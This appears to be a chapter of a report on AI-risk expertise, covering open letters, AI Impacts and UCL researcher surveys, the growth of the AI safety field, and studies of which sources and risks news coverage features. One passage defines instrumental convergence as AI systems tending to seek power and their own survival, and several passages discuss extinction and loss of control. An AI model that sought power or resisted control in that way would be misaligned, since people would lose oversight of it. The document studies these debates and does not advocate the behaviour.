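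Current technical work and inside knowledge give people a more specific kind of authority. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The signers included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. Outsiders cannot see unreleased models, so testimony from people who work with those models is evidence. But that testimony is hard to check, and most of the signers presumably earn their living from the technology they describe.

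Some people gain credibility by giving up money. The blogger Alexander (2026) describes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, drew similar attention in September 2026. Such a sacrifice is good evidence that a person is sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

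Independence from industry removes one reason to doubt a speaker, but it now also makes it harder to study the most capable models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that less than a decade ago a university laboratory could afford to train a language model. Today only a few companies can build the most capable ones, so academics often have to study them from outside or ask the companies for access.

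People whom AI has harmed have another kind of knowledge. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after face recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. He later testified to Congress. Williams could describe what happens when officers treat a computer match as proof, which accuracy tests don't measure. Such experience carries most weight in disputes about existing systems and little in disputes about superintelligence, which has no victims who could testify. Whoever chooses which danger a hearing will address therefore strongly influences who counts as qualified to speak there.

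### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton's departure from Google combined several of these sources. On 1 May 2023, after ten years there, he told the *New York Times* that he had resigned and that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly.

Once Hinton had left his job, listeners no longer had to wonder whether his employer had shaped his words, though he knew no more in May than he had in April. They also could not easily dismiss him as ignorant or hostile, because he was criticising a field he had helped to create. Leaving was a modest sacrifice, since he was 75 and said he was partly retiring.

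Other people had left Google over AI before Hinton did, with less effect. The company forced out Timnit Gebru in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, and dismissed her colleague Margaret Mitchell a few months later. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped to organise protests at Google before leaving in 2019, complained that Hinton had not supported such people when they were taking real risks. Hinton told CNN that their concerns were less existentially serious than his own. He was ranking the critics by the size of the danger they described. Someone who ranked them by the strength of their evidence, or by what they had lost by speaking out, could well have put Gebru first.

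### Drawing the line

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn named this kind of dispute "boundary work" in a 1983 article. The term refers to people's efforts to separate real science from everything else, usually to gain authority or resources, exclude rivals or protect their independence. His main example was John Tyndall, a physicist and public lecturer in Victorian London. Tyndall described science as practical and based on observation when he argued with the clergy, but as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he argued with engineers. Both descriptions had some truth, and he chose the one that excluded his current rival from science.

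People worried about existential risk sometimes count only those who know their own field, AI safety, as experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts and concluded that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to core ideas of AI safety. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like power and their own survival. The least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may mean that they are not experts on this question. But people may also study these ideas because they are already worried, in which case the correlation is little evidence of who is right.

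Critics also classify the people who speak about AI risk. Josh Marshall, who founded the American political news site Talking Points Memo, coined the term "REL nexus" for rationalists, effective altruists and long-termists, three overlapping movements strongly interested in existential risk. He wrote on the site, in *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, that they are everywhere among both the people building AI and the people sounding the alarm about it. The label helps show that many apparently separate voices come from one milieu, but it also lets readers dismiss an argument because of who made it.

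People disagree even about what "AI safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues for defining it simply as any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, although many people in the field speak as if the field were about catastrophes from future systems. A researcher who studies biased hiring software is a safety expert under the simple definition, but a government using the narrower one would have no particular reason to invite that researcher onto a safety panel.

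### Three statements and their signers

Individual scientists can only speak for themselves, so campaigners have tried to create authority by gathering signatures. The Future of Life Institute published the first of three well-known statements, an open letter, on 22 March 2023. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model. They wanted the laboratories and outside experts to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused to pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

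Gebru, Mitchell and two co-authors, whose research the letter cites, replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harm that companies were already causing. They wanted rules to require transparency and prevent the exploitation of workers. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI objected that a six-month pause was far too short. The list of signatories also caused trouble. Pranksters added false signatures in the first days, and Musk, who signed, had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

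On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that over 350 experts and public figures signed it. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the statement proposed no particular policy, people who disagreed about policy could all sign it.

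The organisers said they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared the concern. A researcher who worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. After seeing Hinton's name on a list, the researcher knows that others worry too, and that colleagues have seen the same list. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the same reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* three years later.

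Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan responded to the one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk the day it appeared. They argued that the greatest risks come from people who use technology to gather power and wealth, and that a focus on rogue AI could strengthen those people. Other critics asked why executives who feared extinction kept building AI. The statement's comparison of AI risk with nuclear war also implies a remedy, since people associate nuclear weapons with treaties, inspections and a small number of licensed owners.

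The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed again, joined by Prince Harry, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, the Obama adviser Susan Rice and an AI adviser to the Vatican. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, was among the critics who found the demand too vague to assess. The signers had not explained how a worldwide ban would work, or how scientists could establish that a superintelligence was safe before anyone had built one.

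Most of the people who signed in 2025 had no technical standing, and the organisers did not need them to have any. A list that runs from Bannon to Rice is evidence that a ban would have support across political camps. But lifting the ban would require scientific consensus, and somebody would have to decide which experts' agreement counts. The ban might be lifted at very different times depending on whether a poll covered everyone who publishes on machine learning or only specialists in AI safety.

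### What researchers say when somebody asks them all

Signatures come from people who already agree, so they cannot show what most researchers think. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, tried to find out by surveying authors from leading AI conferences and journals. The latest published wave, from 2024, included 1,580 researchers. According to Alexander, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

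The larger 2023 wave, which first appeared as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), used nearly identical questions. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could contact who had published in six leading venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 (15 percent) answered. It asked each respondent for one of three probabilities, chosen at random: that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, that they would do so within 100 years, or that they would do so because humans were unable to control AI.

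The median answer was 5 percent for two questions and 10 percent for the one about control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 percent for the first question, well above the median of 5 percent because a minority gave very large numbers. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, who ran the survey, report that 38 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

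The control question covers only some of the catastrophes in the first question, so its answer should not have been higher. The survey's forecasts of progress have a bigger inconsistency of the same kind. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about fully automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

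Readers' most common objection is self-selection. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that unconcerned researchers had not opened the email. If researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, and made up 40 percent of respondents, they would be only about 18 percent of those invited. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had declined to take part because he thought the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

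AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers most of this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the group offered to pay respondents, and about 95 percent of those who answered one question finished the survey. Its best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 percent, so activists cannot have produced the result. Sceptics with no interest in the subject may still have ignored the email, since a vague invitation can reduce that bias but not remove it. For comparison, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, which had every reason to be interested, gave a mean of 50.5 percent before the discussion began.

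AI Impacts also discusses whether respondents say "5 percent" when they mean something far smaller. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. AI Impacts replies that it knows of no replication, and that someone who meant a near-zero chance would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5. Both points are reasonable, but an effect this large is a reason to be wary of treating the 5 percent as a measurement.

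### A rival survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) argue that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that demanding a probability hides how unsure they are. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 people included in the analysis, only 3 percent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

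The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Both teams also found that researchers worry about much besides extinction. More than half of the respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts says that researchers seem to express concern about other issues more often than about extinction.

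The 3 percent figure has its own weaknesses. O'Donovan and colleagues put "alignment and control", the worry that AI will not follow human values, in a separate category with another 4 percent, although many people who fear extinction would describe their fear that way. The final sample was also only about 4 percent of those invited, lower than the published response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts says the rival team reported no efforts to reduce or measure bias from people who did not answer.

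O'Donovan and colleagues call their survey result a corrective to the focus on long-term risks, which is slightly at odds with their view that AI researchers have no special insight into the future. They answer in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey shows how the people closest to the technology see its risks, but has no predictive power. That is a fair use of the survey, but it means the result can't be used to estimate the risk of extinction.

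Researchers' opinions may also have shifted since 2024. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports that in 2023 about 35 percent of researchers surveyed wanted slower progress and a similar share wanted it faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys' questions and samples may differ too much to show a trend.

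### Does building AI make someone a good forecaster?

Training a neural network takes different skills from predicting what a society will do with it. Nuclear physicists understood the bomb better than anyone else, but that did not make them authorities on whether governments would use it.

People who build AI have predicted its rate of improvement fairly well. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts underestimated progress, but by less than "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results weaken the common suspicion that people in the industry exaggerate what AI will soon be able to do. But the comparison does not test their forecasts of unemployment or extinction, which depend on laws, firms and voters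 as well as the models.

AI Impacts concedes that expert forecasts are unreliable but gives two reasons to collect them. First, the surveys refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI takes existential risk seriously. Second, governments have to guess about the future even if they leave AI unregulated. The first reason is stronger because it only requires respondents to report their beliefs honestly. The second justifies asking AI researchers, but not asking only them. Economists, historians of technology and people who run hospitals know things about social change that few machine-learning researchers have studied.

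### How AI safety became a field

A person can also become an expert by joining a recognised field, and AI safety hardly existed as one 20 years ago. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) traces how it grew out of both effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar) and the study of existential risk. The paper describes a community held together by career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

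These activities support one another. A student might read a forum, ask a careers charity for advice and take a job at an organisation with the same funder as the charity. Student groups at universities such as Stanford, some also philanthropically funded, bring in newcomers through reading groups and short courses. Newcomers also learn from prizes which questions funders consider important. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for work that would substantially change its estimates of AI risk. That was unusually open-minded for a funder, but entrants still had to argue about the probabilities the funder cared about. FTX collapsed before the fund could award the prizes. Ahmed and colleagues argue that members of this community have since spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, and that their moral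 convictions and claims to knowledge have become hard to separate.

Defenders reply that new fields usually grow this way. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of early molecular biology, and one of its officials named the field. Critics of the AI industry also depend on donors. Gebru's institute, DAIR, started with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. The fear of losing control of machines also predates effective altruism. *Contesting AI Safety*, a critical article in Tech Policy Press, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning in 1960 of "the dominance of the machine".

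The defence rebuts the suggestion that a field with rich patrons must be wrong, but it does less to answer the worry about who checks the work. Molecular biologists had to convince chemists and physicians who did not depend on the Rockefeller Foundation. Transformer says AI safety researchers built their own intellectual world outside the universities, which freed them from academic habits but may also have deprived them of some of academia's strengths. If the same small circle funds, reviews and cites the research, agreement within it is weaker evidence than it seems.

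### Choosing between experts who disagree

Marshall ran into this difficulty. After his first article, a friend told him that strange people can still be right about a risk and sent him a RAND report. In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* (8 October 2026), Marshall wrote that he found the report's recommendations sensible. But when he read the footnotes, they led overwhelmingly to Yudkowsky, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and institutes close to them, the people whose judgement he had decided not to trust. He wrote, "I don’t know who the reliable narrators are."

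In a 2001 article, the philosopher Alvin Goldman examined how a novice can choose between rival experts. A novice usually cannot judge the technical arguments, but can see whether one side keeps failing to answer the other. The novice can also ask what qualifications the rivals have, whether they have interests at stake, how their earlier predictions turned out and how many other experts agree with each of them. Goldman warned that agreement adds weight only to the extent that people reached it by thinking for themselves. If a guru's followers would repeat whatever the guru says, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone.

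Marshall's complaint about the footnotes concerns independence in Goldman's sense, and it is a good reason not to count the RAND report as separate confirmation of Bostrom's views. The surveys provide more independent evidence because they include many researchers who had barely thought about the subject and so were not following a guru. But these researchers also had little expertise on AI risk.

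Judging experts by their interests is no easier. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Alexander answers that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and mentions that LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If a stake in AI discredits warnings, it should also discredit reassurances, which would rule out much of the industry on both sides of the debate.

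Marshall partly avoids the problem of deciding whose risk estimates to trust. He supports making developers show that a new system is safe before they build or release it, and giving public institutions a say in the decision. He bases this on a comparison with munitions, nuclear power and strong cryptography, which governments never left entirely to private inventors. People can find that reasonable without knowing whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 50 percent. The approach works less well for drastic measures. A worldwide ban on superintelligence might postpone cures and would require intrusive inspections, so anyone deciding whether to support it has to rely on someone's estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

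## Whom does the news quote on AI risk, and which risks does it cover?

Most people encounter experts on AI risk in news stories, after a reporter has chosen whom to call and what to ask. Few read the footnotes of a RAND report, as Marshall did, before deciding which experts to believe. Journalists therefore strongly influence whose forecasts the public hears.

### How reporters choose their sources

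A reporter with a few hours to write a story needs sources who answer quickly and probably know the facts. Companies and government departments employ press officers to answer reporters' questions. Quoting an official source also protects the reporter, who can attribute any mistake to that source. AI companies have a further advantage because outsiders know little about a model before its release. In July 2026, the first public accounts of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents came from the companies themselves.

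In 1990, the political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed the indexing hypothesis, which holds that journalists match the range of views in the news to the range in mainstream debate among government officials. Bennett studied how the *New York Times* covered American aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s. Criticism in the newspaper depended heavily on whether Congress was opposing the president, although polls showed that most of the public disliked the policy throughout.

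If Bennett is right, the news quotes outsiders when powerful people disagree. A campaigner who fears that AI will cause human extinction becomes easier to quote once famous scientists and chief executives publicly disagree about that risk. But where the powerful agree, for instance that somebody will build more capable AI whatever happens, the opposing view may go largely unquoted, as the case for negotiation did before the Gulf War.

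Applying indexing theory to AI means counting company leaders among the elite, which Bennett's original version did not do. A proper test would also have to measure the range of elite opinion separately from the range of opinion in the news and check whether they change together. Studies of AI coverage have mostly measured only the news. They often find many company sources, which fits the theory, but reporters may quote companies simply because companies launch the products and cause many of the accidents.

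Reporters also decide what counts as news. In a 1965 study of foreign news, Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge listed qualities that make an event more likely to be reported, such as being sudden, clear, negative and connected with powerful people. A wrongful arrest has several of these qualities, but a hiring program that slightly reduces thousands of applicants' chances has almost none, and those applicants may not know they were harmed. Human extinction would be extremely negative, but it hasn't happened, so campaigners have to create events for reporters to cover, such as the release of a statement with famous signatures.

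When reporters cannot judge a technical dispute, they often quote one expert from each side, which can mislead readers. In 2004, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of 636 articles on global warming that ran in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53 percent of the articles gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although climate scientists overwhelmingly agreed that humans were contributing.

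Experts on AI risk do disagree, so quoting both sides is more defensible, but it can still give a poor picture of the disagreement. A story that quoted only Yampolskiy and LeCun would leave readers unaware that the typical researcher's estimate lies between theirs. None of the large studies of AI news seems to have counted how often reporters quote only the extremes.

### Who gets quoted

In the best-known early count, researchers at the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets in 2018. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry accounted for 33 percent of the unique sources, according to the institute's later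 article *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, and academics for around 17 percent, according to its *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*.

That last paper, from 2019, also examined which academics appeared in British and American news. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reports that the ten most cited scholars in that study took up 70 percent of the space, and that only 6 percent of the experts were women. A single journalist can also write a notable share of the coverage. In another study described in the 2024 paper, Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of 3,098 AI articles published by four outlets over 11 years.

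In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67 percent of the people quoted in the *New York Times*' AI coverage from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Only about 6 percent came from civil society groups. Barakat also noted that some articles called company employees "AI experts", while another called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", which suggests that the field's insiders work in industry.

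The newspaper was suing OpenAI at the time, so frequent quotation can occur even in a hostile relationship. Barakat's figures cover only one newspaper over three months, and the article does not give the number of stories sampled. The British 33 percent and the American 67 percent do not show a trend, because the two studies counted different things in different countries.

A much larger study covers 37,954 articles from 2018 to 2024 in eight leading newspapers in Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States. Economic actors appeared in roughly 85 percent of the articles. British and American newspapers gave noticeably more space to charities, academics and trade unions than Italian and Spanish ones, mainly because they more often published stories with several kinds of source. Such stories were very similar in all four countries.

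The 85 percent is the share of articles that mention an economic actor, whether or not they quote one. In the *Supplementary Materials for ‘Echoes of influence’* (2026), García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín print the instructions they gave to the language model that did the counting. It had to list every organisation that an article mentioned, so an article in which three campaigners attack OpenAI would count. It is hard to write about AI without naming a company, so the differences between countries are more informative than the total.

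More recent evidence from Italy is similar. The Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital rights group, examined 563 articles in the print editions of *Corriere della Sera*, *Il Sole 24 Ore*, *La Repubblica* and *Il Giornale*. It concluded that coverage favours business and technology elites and overlooks critics and people whom AI has harmed.

A high share of company sources matters most if it makes coverage more favorable. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three prominent American dailies, found a generally cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to distant futures. Coverage was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. Quoting someone outside the company may therefore temper coverage more than quoting companies less often. But reporters may also quote only the vendor on a minor product launch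 because nobody disputes it, and then the uncontroversial subject, rather than the lack of a critic, would explain the positive tone.

Business news is even more positive about AI, at least in Denmark. In the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), coders judged 47 percent of articles positive, 32 percent neutral and 21 percent negative. Trade publications were more positive than national news media, and articles about regulation or employees were more critical than those about strategy.

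No published count for 2025 or 2026 appears to divide quotations among company staff, academics, officials, campaigners and people harmed by AI. None of the older figures gives a separate share for people harmed by AI. These gaps make it hard to know who had standing in the debate about the July 2026 incidents.

Even a new count of quoted sources would need better categories. The industry is divided about the risk, so a source's employer is a poor guide to what they will say. A press officer who denies a danger, an engineer who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a chip salesman, and a laboratory head who warns of extinction would all count as industry.

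### What changed after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. This selection is closer to what ordinary readers see than the *New York Times* articles that studies usually rely on. They left out the *Times* because of its paywall.

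In the body of the paper, the monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, though the abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention. Coverage grew about tenfold at the five Indian sites, which had hardly covered AI before. The team found the articles through Google, which may favour newer pages, so the true increase could be smaller still.

To see how the content changed, Ryazanov and colleagues ran a program over 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. It labelled the situations that the words evoke, such as making a statement, holding a position of leadership or giving a warning. Linguists also call these frames, though they are much narrower than Entman's. Statements rose from 2.5 to 3.5 percent of all labels, and leadership from 0.6 to 1.1 percent. From this, the researchers concluded that experts and political leaders had become more central to the discussion.

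That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because they did not count who was speaking. The leadership label covers chief executives as well as ministers, and their example is a sentence about OpenAI's Sam Altman. The statement label also covers sentences in which a chatbot "said" something, which became more common once people could talk to chatbots. It is safer to say that the news included more quotations and more mentions of people in charge.

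The change in tone is clearer. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and warnings became three times as common relative to other labels. Two people then read 400 sentences with a danger label and found that AI itself was the source of the danger in about a third of those written before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those written after. Some of the new worries were specific, such as fraud and cheating in exams, but vague references to a threat from AI also roughly doubled.

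In both halves of the year, about 1.9 percent of articles about AI mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Because AI coverage as a whole grew, the number of articles mentioning it rose from 15 to 100, and general news readers would have come across the idea far more often.

These findings come from a turning point in 2022 and 2023 and can't be assumed to describe coverage today. Article counts also show only what was available to readers, who may have skipped, forgotten or disbelieved it.

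### Which risks the news covers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares the AI risks covered in news from 27 countries, using 16,312 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. Each article described at least one negative effect of AI. About half (50.6 percent) covered risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9 percent covered legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 percent and environmental damage in 1.9 percent.

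Extinction was a minor theme in this period, even though the period included the open letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023. Its share was 7.2 percent of articles about harm and less than 3 percent of all 42,853 AI articles the team collected. Its share of articles about harm was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9 percent, and lowest in Africa.

The team sorted the harms into 12 broad categories but left six out of the ranking because their language model missed too many cases of them. One of the six was the concentration of power, a central concern of people who stress present harms, so the study doesn't show whether the news neglects it.

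The same researchers published a second study in July, with fewer countries and a more accurate classifier. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mention each kind of risk, and an article can count in several rows. The first column pools the study's country counts.

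| Risk | All | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.1 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33.1 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.1 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 19.1 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
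| Misinformation | 19.0 | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Privacy and security | 14.9 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Allaham and colleagues compared this ranking with a research ranking from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 existing classifications of AI risk from academia, government and industry. Malicious use ranks second in the news and third in the repository, while misinformation ranks fifth in the news and last of the seven in the repository. Allaham and colleagues concluded that journalists give more weight than researchers to tangible effects on society.

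### How the ranking was made

The news side of that comparison took several steps, and each one could have changed the order.

1. The team compiled 40 search terms, such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". They took 31 from *New York Times* articles and nine from reports in a database of AI failures.
2. They searched GDELT, a large index of world news, and found 921,057 links. They then kept the 178,172 that came from a list of recognised news sites.
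3. They tried to download these articles and succeeded with 31,252, or 17.5 percent. Most of the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages.
4. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether each article described any effect of AI. It answered yes for 20,935.
5. The model summarised every negative effect in those articles. This produced 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles.
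6. The model put each summary into one of the seven risk categories, or into "other".
7. For each category, the team counted the articles with at least one such summary and divided by the total number of articles.

The researchers checked how the model sorted a sample of 300 summaries into categories against their own sorting, and it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is good, but not good enough to settle the order in the middle of the ranking, where system safety leads misinformation by 2,366 articles to 2,359.

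Socioeconomic harm ranks first overall because it ranks first in the United States, which supplied almost two thirds of the articles. It also ranks first in South Africa, but malicious use ranks first in the other four countries and would narrowly lead overall if each country counted equally.

For some countries, most of the articles came from a single newspaper. The *Jerusalem Post* supplied 190 of the 266 Israeli articles, and the *Daily Maverick* supplied 148 of the 206 from South Africa. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the attention to discrimination in these two countries may reflect the conflicts in the Middle East and the legacy of apartheid, but it may equally reflect the interests of the editors at these two newspapers.

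The categories also differ in breadth. Socioeconomic and environmental harm covers inequality, lost jobs, the devaluing of creative work, concentrated power, competition between developers, weak regulation and pollution, so news coverage is more likely to fall under it than under a narrow category such as privacy. System safety covers both human extinction and chatbots that give unreliable answers, so its 19 percent figure is a poor measure of how often the news discusses loss of control.

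Misinformation ranks higher among the news media's concerns than among researchers', but the ranks don't show that researchers neglect it. It comes last in the repository, yet 46 percent of the documents there mention it, compared with 19 percent of the news articles. Malicious use appears in 71 percent of the documents and 33 percent of the articles. The documents tend to mention more risks because people who classify AI risks try to list all of them, whereas a reporter usually writes about one event.

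### The same risk on the left and the right

Allaham and colleagues used the website Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of news outlets' political leaning for the American articles. In the July study, malicious use appeared in 43.1 percent of articles from outlets rated "right" and 36.2 percent of those from outlets rated "left". The figures for discrimination and toxic content were 36.1 and 24.9 percent, respectively.

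Right-wing and left-wing outlets both covered discrimination by AI, but their examples show that they disagreed about who its victims were. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a false face recognition match that led police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. A law that satisfied one group of outlets might well alarm the other.

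Right-wing outlets also covered extinction more often. In the January study, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of their articles worldwide, compared with 6.8 percent of those from left-wing outlets. The right-wing figure for Oceania was 23.1 percent, but this is probably due to a small sample. Three articles out of 13 would produce that percentage, and according to the paper, right-wing outlets were only marginally present in the region.

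The two studies seem to contradict each other on one point. In January, right-wing outlets in North America led coverage of "societal" risks, with 58.8 percent. In July, American right-wing outlets paid the least attention to "socioeconomic and environmental" risks, with 25.7 percent. The most likely explanation is that the studies categorized risks differently. The first counted political deception and manipulation as a societal risk, while the second put deliberate disinformation under malicious use. Either result alone could mislead readers about what these outlets care about.

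The "right" group in the July study was narrow, with five sites, including Hot Air and NewsBusters, supplying nearly all of its American articles. The study classed *Forbes*, *Fortune* and Fox Business as "right-center", a group that gave socioeconomic risks more attention than any other group did.

### Three debates beneath the topics

Counts of this kind require categories chosen in advance, but Anthis and colleagues derived theirs from 371,312 newspaper articles and 1,391,195 posts by verified Twitter accounts. Their software placed words used in similar ways close together in a mathematical space, then identified clusters. One cluster contained "discrimination", "racial" and "stereotypes", and the researchers labelled it "bias". They used such topics as prompts in interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

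Besides the debate about AI's mind, they identified one about method and one about morality. The debate about method is over whether AI is a system of rules that engineers write or a set of abilities that emerge when developers train a model with enormous computing power. The debate about morality is over how people should use AI, and especially whether to slow or speed up its development.

The debate about method affects who can be blamed. An investigator can in principle find out which engineers wrote a faulty rule. But if an ability emerged in training, the company can say that nobody put it there, and its critics can answer that this is a reason not to release the model.

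Public texts tended to focus on institutions that people usually hold responsible, such as companies and governments, while the professionals interviewed most often blamed the data. One, whom the researchers call Paul, said, "There's no such thing as bias in an AI." But another, Manish, thought developers had no right to use bad data as an excuse. A third described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with nobody accountable for the whole.

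These professionals do not represent the industry as a whole. The researchers found them through the attendance lists of LinkedIn events. Half lived in the United States, and 77 percent were men. The newspaper articles end in June 2024 and the Twitter posts in April 2023, well before AI agents were breaking into companies. Still, the interviews suggest that the choice of source can shape a story. A reporter who asks only developers why a system discriminated may well get an explanation about data, and will need other sources to find out who chose the data and who decided that the system was good enough to use.

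## How do AI companies present themselves as the right people to manage the danger?

AI companies publish a great deal about safety on their own websites, where customers, officials and journalists can read it, so they do not depend on reporters to explain the danger. They describe the risks and who is already dealing with them, usually the company itself.

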